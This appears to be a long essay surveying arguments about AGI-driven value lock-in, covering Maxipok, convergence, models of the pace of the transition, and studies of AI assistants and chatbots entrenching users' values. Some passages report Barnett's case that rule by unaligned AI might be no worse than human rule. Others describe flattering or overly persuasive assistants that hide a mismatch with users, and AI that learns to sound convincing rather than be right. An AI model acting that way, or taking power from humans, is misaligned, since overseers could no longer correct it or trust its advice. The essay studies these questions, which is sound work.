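### Competition and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would produce stable values or world domination. He points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but programmers keep changing it and it still decays. Hanson thinks a single power could take over only if one AI suddenly leapt far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects it would meet competing aliens in about a billion years.

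The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* partly answer doubts about lock-in, because no company has ever been able to consult an exact copy of its founder or test every employee in thousands of simulated crises. An alliance or a treaty could also bring about lock-in without a sudden leap by one AI. And a billion years would be long enough for bad values to do enormous harm.

Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer if several powers remain, because scrupulous countries might have to lower their standards to keep up with their rivals. The AI researcher Beren Millidge traces human values to this kind of pressure in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. Millidge also argues that when the pressure eases, the resulting slack causes values to drift. A dominant institution could use its slack to prevent this drift, but equally matched rivals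 might have none.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AGI could weaken the link between a group's values and its success in competition. An AI that wants to spread a religion and one that wants to maximise pleasure have the same reasons to gather resources and defend themselves, and might do so equally well. Competition would then have less effect on which values survived. This is less plausible for values that restrict how a group competes, such as a refusal to exploit digital minds. As Hanson notes, competition in a stable universe might eventually settle on the fittest values, which would be another kind of lock-in.

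Schliesser objects to treating technology as the decisive cause of lock-in. Writing helped ideas last, but it also produced far more of them. MacAskill cites China's Hundred Schools of Thought as an age of open debate, and Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. Many philosophies flourished while no empire could impose one. On this view, people who fear lock-in should pay more attention to institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. Unlike writing, AGI could enforce a doctrine as well as record it, but whether anyone could impose one worldwide would still depend on how power was divided.

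### Judging which lock-in is better

Even if people could cause lock-in, they might not know which kind to prefer. A commenter on Schliesser's essay compared long-term planning to a ruler's attempt in the year 1000 to make people in our time happier. This is a strong argument against detailed plans, and MacAskill agrees with much of it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that nobody knows enough to aim for a particular utopia. According to Wiblin's summary, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make unseen errors permanent.

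Avoiding the worst outcomes requires less foresight. We can reasonably expect a society that can correct its mistakes to do better than one that has banned discussing them, even if we don't know what either will look like in a million years. It is much harder to predict how a political decision made now, including one to slow AI down, would change the odds of ending up with the first society rather than the second.

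### Does the pace change the outcome or only the date?

If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this a solid reason to expect at least some features of the world to stabilise. It is also a problem for the argument that we should slow the AI transition to avoid lock-in, because a delay might only postpone the same result.

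Suppose that once AGI arrives, there is a 4 per cent chance each year of flawed lock-in and a 1 per cent chance of a secure settlement that stays open to correction. The probability that flawed lock-in comes first is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Neither postponing AGI by 20 years nor halving both yearly chances changes this figure. Slowing down helps only if it makes flawed lock-in less likely relative to a secure settlement. If it made both yearly chances 2 per cent, the probability would fall to 50 per cent.

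Fast change could make lock-in more likely by frightening rulers into entrenching themselves. If AGI packed decades of upheaval into a few years, leaders who wanted only to keep power and stay safe during their own lifetimes would need much more stable institutions than any that exist today. They might build central enforcement and mass surveillance to get through the upheaval, and then find it easy to extend their rule. MacAskill adds that new biological weapons would give even well-meaning governments a reason to build the same systems. A slower transition would reduce this pressure and make it less likely that a small lead turned into permanent dominance.

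Other routes to lock-in depend less on speed. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them whether settlement begins in 2050 or 2150. A slower transition would then help only if it led to a fairer division or owners with better values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that early stability could protect a long period of reflection, so even a fast transition might leave the most important choices open. The people who first secured power would have to want that reflection and still want it once nobody could remove them.

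## Whether a surviving civilisation would come to good values anyway

If nearly every civilisation that survived ended up about as good as it could be, the main danger of haste would be extinction, and slowing AI for the sake of better values would guard against only a small loss. Bostrom has suggested that this might be so, which would support Maxipok, the rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

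### Two clusters of futures

Bostrom considers the idea of existential risk most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi quote him giving two reasons to expect this: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get closer and closer to the best possible course.

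*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this picture Dichotomy, and adds the condition that no action can put the future between the two clusters. If differences within each cluster are small, the only way to do much good is to make the high cluster more likely, which is the aim of Maxipok.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate Bostrom's remark with a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough, while the rest escape. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might be good enough to reach 90 per cent eventually.

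Dichotomy, the claim that futures form a high-value cluster and a low-value one, does not by itself support haste. Even if it is true, a peaceful and prosperous civilisation with slightly mistaken values might belong in the low cluster. Locking in those values would then be an existential catastrophe, and so something to avoid under Maxipok. A defender of haste must also claim that ordinary, decent survivors would end up in the high cluster.

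### Great wealth and weak consciences

One argument for that claim starts from the fact that most people care a great deal about themselves and at least a little about doing good. Their desires for themselves level off as they grow richer, but there is always more good to do. If a person spends x on themselves and y on moral aims, economists can write their satisfaction as

U = f(x) + g(y),

where f flattens out and g keeps rising in a straight line. Suppose that f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y ÷ 1,000,000, with both amounts in dollars. This person spends the first million dollars on themselves and everything after that on moral aims. With $50,000 they give nothing away, and with $1 billion they give away 99.9 per cent. If advanced AI made everyone enormously rich, even weak consciences might direct most of the world's resources.

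MacAskill and Assadi reply that the surplus would go to whichever desires level off most slowly, and these need not be moral. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. One person who wants to be the richest is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Sincere believers might also spend their surplus on building endless temples to their god, which would do little good if their religion is mistaken.

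Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, looks at how much billionaires give away now. They own about $16 trillion in total, which at a 5 per cent return would earn $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that. This is only weak evidence of how the owner of a galaxy would behave, since some billionaires may plan to give later and none is nearly that rich.

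Altruists might also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth, because people who care about future generations are more willing to save. But this would take a long time, and a fast transition could settle the most important questions before altruists had gained much influence.

### Rulers who don't want to know

Some readers of early drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a global dictatorship would probably turn out well, because the dictator would work out what was valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi find this very implausible. Society could be anything from wonderful to horrific, depending on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would change the dictator's desires, the dictator could refuse to hear moral arguments, or commit resources to the original plan so that nobody could divert them later.

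A freer society might do better, and people today already seem to agree on a lot, since nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology, the first might design minds that feel constant bliss and want nothing, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

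Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done little moral reflection, so their present agreement may not last as they reflect more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a divine revelation, but the United States government had been pressing it hard to do so. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

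The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery are evidence that values improve. But we learned our values from the same history we are judging, so it is no surprise that we approve of where it led. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, an advantage that could disappear when human labour no longer matters. And many past victims of injustice won their rights by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do and digital minds may not be able to do.

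### How one mistake could spoil the future

If most futures were very good, a civilisation could still reach one without agreeing on much. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), one of the essays in *Better Futures*, argues that few futures are very good and that they are hard to reach. It compares humanity's task to sailing to a small, distant island.

Their standard is the best feasible future, defined as one so good that humanity has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing as well. A "eutopia" achieves at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future at least half. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

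Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a happy, free and peaceful society without poverty might not pass that test as easily as many people would expect, because it could contain a terrible mistake that its inhabitants never noticed. Their clearest example is digital minds. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 future beings are digital, that people own them as they own software today, and that their lives are a tenth as good as they could be. Even if every human life were perfect, total wellbeing would be only about 10 per cent of what it could have been. Nobody would have to be suffering, and the owners might think they lived in a utopia.

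Letting fast-copying digital minds outvote humans could also be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Other choices could also go wrong in either direction. A society might create too few people or too many. It might treat pleasure as the whole of a good life, or neglect pleasure. It might give distant galaxies to people who waste them, or leave empty galaxies that could have supported flourishing lives.

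The value of the future may behave more like a product of several factors than a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If there are five factors and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches about 0.48, so the average future achieves less than 7 per cent of that value.

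This model assumes that doing well on one factor doesn't make doing well on the others more likely. If all five scores were instead always equal, because each depended only on how wise the society was, the average product would be 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. That is much better, but still far below half of the best.

*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a discussion in which one reader asked why anyone should aim for a target as small as a near-best future. The reader argued that people who miss it may not reach a good future at all, whereas people who keep improving the world they know will at least gain something along the way. MacAskill, who opposes aiming for any particular utopia, would aim instead for what he calls "viatopia", a condition in which society faces little existential risk, still has many options and can find its own way to a near-best future. That answers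 part of the objection, though people could also disagree about which societies are in that condition.

### Mistakes nobody has noticed yet

Serious moral mistakes seem to be normal in history. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. Williams uses the term for serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, as many Americans did for slavery.

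Nearly every past society did things we now condemn, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents or grandparents grew up with racial segregation.

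Williams also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. A society can be wrong about who matters, what harms them, how to punish crime, what it owes to the poor and much else. Suppose that we are 95 per cent confident of having avoided catastrophe on each of 15 independent questions. The chance that we have avoided it on all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that we are getting at least one badly wrong. Williams thinks this is optimistic, because a full list would be longer and some of the errors much more likely than 5 per cent. On the other hand, if mistakes tend to occur together, the chance of having made none is higher than 46 per cent.

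The argument assumes that a whole society can be wrong about morality. It also concerns wrongdoing, and a society could do serious wrong without losing most of the value of the future, as long as later generations could correct its mistakes. Rome's slaves suffered terribly, but Rome could not make slavery permanent. If Rome had been able to enforce its values for ever, its failure to see that slavery was wrong would have done far more harm.

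### If value has a ceiling

One could also defend optimism by supposing that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy people in one solar system are already nearly as good as any possible future, a great many futures would come close to the limit, and humanity would need little precision to reach one.

The limit would have to fall within a certain range. If it were too low, the world might already be near it, leaving little reason to care about the long-term future. If it were very high, most futures would fall well short. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that a limit on the value of the whole universe might make no practical difference. If many alien civilisations exist, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range a curve that flattens out is nearly a straight line. On a straight-line view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way but no other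 galaxy would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

The limit might apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose that good and bad have separate limits, equally far from zero, and that one happy solar system is more than halfway to the upper limit, while one miserable solar system is more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach with happy people, except for one star where everyone suffered, would then lose more than half of the possible value. On this view, a civilisation could easily produce enough good, but it would have to prevent almost all harm.

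Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this result, and most decent futures then count as great. But it also has the strange consequence that adding one happy solar system to a vast civilisation whose misery exactly cancels its happiness would raise it from no better than extinction to almost the best possible future.

If badness has no limit, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny risk of such a future would outweigh every good one, and it might be better for humanity to die out. This is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends, and it doesn't make the prospect of cruel values becoming permanent any less worrying.

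### Are the best uses of resources a thousand times better?

Futures would also fall into two clusters if the best way to use resources were vastly better than almost anything else a civilisation might do. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim "Extremity of the Best". In their precise version, all other likely uses that do some good achieve on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best likely uses would from the same resources.

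Suppose, for example, that pleasure is all that matters, and that one design of computer produces it as efficiently as possible. A civilisation that built these computers everywhere would be enormously good. Any other civilisation would have less than 0.1 per cent of that value, even if its people lived in freedom and comfort. Nearly all futures would then be close to the best or close to worthless.

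Any estimate of how good the future will be has to be based on what future people would probably do. It isn't enough that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars, but General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

Evidence is mixed on whether the most intense pleasures are far stronger than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

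MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years. If you prefer the first option, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than your own best moments. But we may be unable to imagine that experience. Evolution made it much easier to cause humans agony than ecstasy, because an animal can lose its life in minutes but can't gain anything comparable as quickly, and other minds might not have this bias.

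MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the thousandfold claim. *No Easy Eutopia* needs only a much weaker claim, because a future fails to be mostly great if it uses its resources less than half as well as possible. If the thousandfold claim is true, haste looks worse, because a society that locked in pleasant but ordinary values would lose over 99.9 per cent of what it could have achieved.

### Dividing the universe

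Even then, the future might not be all-or-nothing, because different groups could control different parts of it. If people who wanted the best use of resources held 30 per cent of the galaxies, the future would achieve about 30 per cent of its potential. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as one of two general reasons to reject Dichotomy. A small change in who holds power could therefore matter a great deal, even if it prevented no existential catastrophe.

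Their other reason is uncertainty, since someone who gives equal weight to a two-cluster future and to one that could fall anywhere in between should not, overall, expect two clusters. That conclusion could be wrong if the best futures were far more valuable on the two-cluster theory, because that theory would then deserve more weight. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories on which the best is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest, with no natural place to stop.

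Groups with different values could also trade. Forethought's essay on convergence gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Because other collectors care less about those coins, he can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Similarly, people who want a pleasant society in the Milky Way might be happy to leave the other galaxies to a minority who want to create as many good lives as possible. Both groups would then get nearly everything they want.

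Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between people with good values and others is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but it can fail in several ways. If two groups each want to fill the whole universe with something different, neither gains much by trading. A majority might ban what a minority values most. A group might also extort concessions by threatening to create suffering that another group wants to prevent, and carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh all the benefits of trade. People with good values also can't bargain if they have nothing to offer, so a fast transition that left one company or ruler in control would remove much of the hope that trade provides.

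In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated Flourishing, the share of its potential that a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve, at below 1 per cent. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after considering the possibility of convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer analysis. Nobody can check these estimates, but even if the true figure were two or three times higher, most of the possible value would still be at stake.

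### Would AI do worse than humans?

The surviving civilisation need not be human. Barnett complains that defenders of delay rarely show why AI rule would be worse in utilitarian terms, which depends on what AIs would value. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett judges futures by their total wellbeing, whoever has it, and finds no clear reason to expect AI systems that don't share human preferences to produce less of it than humans would.

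Barnett argues that such an AI could be conscious and enjoy its work even if, as people often imagine, it turned the universe into paperclips. A desire for a luxury watch seems no nobler than a desire for a paperclip, yet satisfying it can make a person happy. Consciousness may not be rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses. Because developers train AI largely on human writing, it will probably also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.

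Humans are not very utilitarian. Few people want to create happy beings for the beings' own sake, and most farm animals are bred to be eaten. Barnett expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Many would also want to protect wild nature, even where data centres could instead support huge numbers of happy digital minds.

Barnett points out that one could reverse the usual argument for delay. If AI would develop better values than humans, a slower transition might entrench the worse human ones. Barnett claims only that this view has about as much evidence behind it as the opposite one.

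Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks people are too quick to compare AI to their children, when it might equally resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising its profits. Other critics argue that most of the value in a utilitarian future would come from people deliberately trying to create the best lives, rather than from ordinary consumption. Some humans are known to want this, but nobody knows what unaligned AI would want. Barnett answers that happiness pursued selfishly counts just as much.

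Humans who stay in control can hand power to AI later if they come to believe that it would use power better, but they probably couldn't regain power after handing it over. This gives them a reason to wait even if Barnett is right that the evidence is evenly balanced, though the reason is weaker if people who stay in power would never agree to give it up.

### What depends on moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, humans, AI systems and aliens might all discover the same moral facts, much as they might discover the same mathematics. This possibility is the best hope that a civilisation starting with poor values would come to good ones.

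The Forethought essay accepts that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but warns that knowing what is good may not be enough. The truth might strike most people as bizarre, and they might feel no desire to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives a person some motive to do it. If it doesn't, people could all agree about what is good and still ignore it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If it does, people who like their present way of life have a reason to avoid finding out what is right, as a dictator might by refusing to listen to moral arguments.

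Antirealists deny that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Many hold that a person's true values are the ones they would have after ideal reflection. On this view, people would have less trouble wanting what is good by their own standards, but little reason to expect others to agree with them. Suppose two people both became convinced that only pleasure matters. They would still have to decide which of countless possible experiences was the most pleasant, and what kind of mind should have it. With no fact to settle the matter, shared human instincts are far too vague to lead them to the same answer.

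Many people expect that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection but that AI would not agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument makes this less plausible. If the target is very small, being human isn't enough to lead people to it. Something about the world or about arguments about values would have to lead them there, and that might guide AI as well. On this view, either a wide range of beings would converge or hardly any would, and human rule wouldn't obviously be much better than AI rule in either case.

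Broad convergence would not make haste safe, because people would need favourable conditions and enough time to reach agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill list early lock-in among the things that could prevent this agreement. If hardly anyone would ever converge, slowing down would help less, though it might keep power divided among enough groups for them to trade. The lock-in case for slowing down is therefore strongest if people can come to better values but won't do so automatically, and if they would use the extra years well.

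## Whether more time would produce better values

A commenter on Grace's post asked, "What is the mechanism, specifically, by which going slower will yield more 'care'?" The commenter also asked how care would lead to a better outcome, and said they had found nothing in the history of technology to suggest that people must choose between speed and good results.

One reader answered that people rarely find the best design first, so more time gives them a chance to find a better one, or a better way of deciding together. Another pointed out that people usually learn to handle a new technology by trial and error. AI may allow much less of that, so getting things right the first time matters more.

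These replies explain how extra years could help if people used them well. But a government with five more years might use them for reform or for its next election campaign. No one has been able to compare a civilisation that rushed into advanced AI with one that moved slowly, so the evidence comes from loose historical comparisons, mathematical models and studies of today's chatbots.

### Years and stages

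Some kinds of preparation depend mainly on how much time passes. Courts hear cases, voters replace governments, and children grow up with different ideas from their parents, and none of this happens much faster when AI advances faster. Other kinds depend on how far AI has come. For example, nobody could study how people behave towards AI companions until those companions existed.

Suppose AI will pass through ten stages, one a year, before lock-in becomes possible. If society's readiness grows by one point with each year and three with each stage, it will reach 40 points. Taking twice as long over the same ten stages would raise this to 50. If readiness instead grows by three points with each year and one with each stage, the same slowdown would raise it from 40 points to 70.

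AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the related objection that safety work probably goes best just before developers build the dangerous system, as in Bostrom's models. This seems less true of values, since people have mostly changed their moral views through argument, protest and the replacement of one generation by the next. But some moral questions about AI also depend on how far the technology has developed. People may not be able to say much about what digital minds are owed until they know what such minds are like.

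### Keyboards, constitutions and slavery

One of Grace's readers gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an early choice with a poor result. Economists dispute whether the alternatives are better by enough to justify retraining typists. If they aren't, QWERTY has done little harm. The example also doesn't show that a slower start would have helped, because the makers of early typewriters could have taken another ten years and still designed a keyboard to suit the machines they had.

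Constitutions are a closer comparison, because people write them to bind their successors. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) took a random sample of 150 of the 806 national constitutions adopted since 1789 and found how long the drafting process took for 148 of them. The average was 16 months and the median was ten.

In Romania, a new cabinet took power on 12 February 1938, published a constitution nine days later and held a referendum three days after that, with oral voting under a state of siege. At the other extreme, Myanmar's 2008 constitution took 17 years, most of them in secret. Ginsburg and colleagues have the impression that both very fast and very slow processes tend to happen in countries that aren't democracies. The public has no time to organise during a fast process and stops paying attention during a slow one. They call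 this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that more time is not always better.

Japan's 1946 constitution, which is still in force, is a difficult case for the view that haste makes bad institutions. A small group of American officials drafted its basic form in a little over a week, and the whole process took eight months.

Ginsburg and colleagues found much speculation but little evidence about how the process of writing a constitution affects the result. In a preliminary test of their own, they sorted 411 constitutions by who had led the process and compared how much formal power each type gave the legislature. Constitutions that came from presidents, kings and other executives gave legislatures significantly less power. Legislatures that wrote constitutions gave themselves no more power than specially elected assemblies gave legislatures. This suggests that a rushed transition might do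 most of its harm by leaving the drafting to whoever already holds executive power, though the study did not test the effect of speed.

Careful drafters also make mistakes. After the fall of communism, Václav Havel insisted on proportional voting for the body that was to write a new constitution. This let in Communists who then obstructed its work.

Most countries have been able to correct such mistakes fairly soon. The average national constitution has lasted only 16 years, according to the Illinois News Bureau. This is very far from lock-in, which limits what we can learn about lock-in from constitutions. If a hasty constitution fails and a country replaces it within a generation, the haste did limited damage. If an AGI enforced the first draft forever, countries could no longer replace it.

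In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. If so, abolition is poor evidence that time alone improves values. Slavery had survived thousands of years of human reflection, and on his account it ended because a campaign against it happened to arise and win. Delaying lock-in by ten years would give another such campaign a chance to begin, but the campaign might also lose during those years.

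### Assistants that hold on to the past

People will probably use AI during any extra years, which may affect how their values develop. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and acts on them, which nudges the user back towards those values.

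For one user and one assistant, the main equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would best suit present circumstances. The user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they admit the usage is unusual.

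If circumstances change at a constant speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by a constant distance:

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ).

Without an assistant, the lag would be v ÷ w. The assistant doubles that lag in the default settings, where its influence (α) and the rate at which it updates its picture (λ) are both 0.1. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is six times as large as it would be without an assistant. If λ also rises to 0.5, the lag is only twice as large.

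Users might not notice any of this, because the distance between their values and the assistant's picture of those values is v ÷ λ, however strong the assistant's influence is. In the model, people decide how much to rely on an assistant by how well it matches their own values, and on the default settings they would rely on it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". A flattering assistant makes it worse by hiding the small mismatch.

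They also simulated 1,000 users who were influenced by one another as well as by their assistants. After a sudden change in circumstances, users took much longer to recover when assistants had a strong influence (α above 0.25) and learned slowly (λ below 0.1). After an extreme change, a population with an α of 0.5 was still badly adapted when the simulation ended about 120 steps later.

Whether those values had frozen is another matter. Solving the equations for a single user, a calculation that isn't in the paper, shows how long it takes to close half the gap after a sudden change:

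| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 |

As long as w and λ are both above zero, the gap eventually disappears. Values freeze permanently only if the assistant never updates its picture or the user stops learning from the world. Otherwise, values in the model change slowly.

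The delay can spread from people to institutions. In one extension, circumstances partly follow public opinion, as laws and customs do. If institutions adjust to people as fast as people adjust to circumstances, society moves at half the speed that outside events would otherwise set. An assistant with the default settings would reduce that fraction to a third, and one with an α of 0.5 would reduce it to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

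The formula for the lag also offers something close to the mechanism that Grace's commenter asked for. The lag is proportional to v, the speed at which circumstances change, so a slower AI transition that halved v would also halve how far people's values trail behind. This expresses mathematically MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that human learning won't speed up along with technology. It would also help if assistants learned faster, or if they pulled less strongly whenever circumstances changed, which is the remedy Tomašev and colleagues prefer.

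But in the model, values count as better simply because they fit the times. If a society turned cruel, someone who refused to go along would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an assistant that keeps to its user's old values might protect people when human rights are under attack. They also assume that the same people stay in the population throughout, so the results apply within a generation at most, whereas lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it lasts at least millions of years.

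### Beliefs that echo

People could also lose the variety of opinion that lets them discover their mistakes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could cause this by learning people's beliefs and repeating them back. Users take the answers as independent evidence, become more confident in their beliefs, and express that confidence in the conversations from which the next version of the model learns.

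In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each makes noisy measurements, tells an AI what they believe, and hears back a summary of everyone's beliefs. Because that summary already contains their own opinion, they count the same evidence twice. Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief and b the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If there are n people, the group is certain to settle on a false answer whenever

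n × a × b > 1.

Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. In a group of 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross it. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical tests, groups with a product of 0.9 moved towards the right answer, while those with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong one every time.

A large population doesn't automatically meet this condition, because people give each opinion less weight when there are many opinions. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could pull a society back towards the truth.

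They then had 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, discuss controversial claims from Reddit with a simulated expert. One claim was that falling populations are good for young people. The expert knew only what the group believed. Opinions started out divided, but on all four topics they ended up bunched near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, so the experiment shows what happens if people trust AI this way but not whether they do.

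Evidence from real users is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the ideas in these conversations into a tree to measure how far apart any two were, and looked mainly at ideas about morality, politics or religion. These ideas became less diverse over time among people using GPT-4, but more diverse among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

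The best support for their hypothesis comes from three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards each time. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a fall in diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues aren't sure what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary.

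A year of slightly less varied messages is far from permanent rule by one set of values, but if the effect is real, it complicates the case for waiting. A pause on more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily stop companies from retraining existing models on their users' conversations. People might then spend the extra years becoming more confident in what they already believed.

### Asking AI for help

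MacAskill hopes that AI will speed up moral thinking as well as technology, which would make a later pause more useful than an early one. He would like developers to train AI for this work early, so that it can help months sooner, and to make sure that the people in charge listen to it.

MacAskill also expects the first months of a slowdown to be the most valuable. He thinks each doubling of the time available adds at most as much value as the one before. On this view, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Research usually has diminishing returns, and even a short pause would keep people from being taken by surprise.

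Wei Dai, who raised the problem of shared reasoning flaws in a locked-in civilisation, thinks that at least one of the major problems probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades. People may have to understand consciousness before they can know how to treat AI. They may also have to work out what philosophy is and how it makes progress (metaphilosophy) to protect themselves from AI that manipulates them. Judging by related fields, metaphilosophy alone could take decades.

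Dai also disputes the idea that returns must diminish from the start. In one of Dai's examples, a problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solved without any extra time, and every ten units of time halve the remaining chance of failure. If the units are years and there are four such problems, all of which people must solve, the chances are as follows:

| Extra years | One problem | All four |
|---|---|---|
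| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With a single problem, the second decade helps half as much as the first, but with four, it helps slightly more. These numbers are made up, but they show that MacAskill's conclusion depends on the problems being fairly separate, or on partial success being worth having. Dai adds that a long pause might produce a generation with enhanced intelligence. Dai also suggests that people might at some point become wise enough to make a good decision about AI, which would make the last bit of progress before that point very valuable.

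They disagree more deeply about whether people could trust AI's help. Engineers can test a bridge, but human judgement is the only test we have for moral philosophy. An AI trained to satisfy that judgement might learn to sound convincing more easily than it learns to be right. Different systems might also give leaders different answers. One participant in the discussion asked four companies' chatbots to propose ethical frameworks. Grok's put truth above compromise, Claude's emphasised caution about harm and ChatGPT's emphasised consensus. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that people could get the advice they want by choosing which AI to ask.

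AI can change minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was debating, was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time. In another, short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result is encouraging because the AI was arguing against false beliefs. But on a moral question with no agreed answer, researchers could not easily tell whether an AI that changed people's minds had enlightened or misled them.

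Another participant set out a more optimistic view, without necessarily endorsing it. If AI matched the best human philosophers on today's questions, there would be no particular reason to expect it to do worse than they would on new ones. It would also work much faster, and the realistic alternative would be busy politicians who have done little philosophy. Even Dai thinks AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, which is some reason for caution about relying on AI for this yet.

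In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) attributes the problem to human faults. People have no moral theory that works in all cases, are bad at long-term strategy, and greatly overestimate how good they are at both. They care a lot about power and status but seldom admit it when they discuss the future. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. Dai suspects that AI assistance wouldn't fix these faults, because the people judging the help would still have them.

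A reader of the essay objected that the list treats some useful habits as defects. The desire for status, for example, motivates people to work, and a society that gave its highest honours to philosophers might get little done. The reader thought the real obstacle was that people cooperate badly on a large scale. In that case, extra time would help most if governments used it to learn to make and keep agreements.

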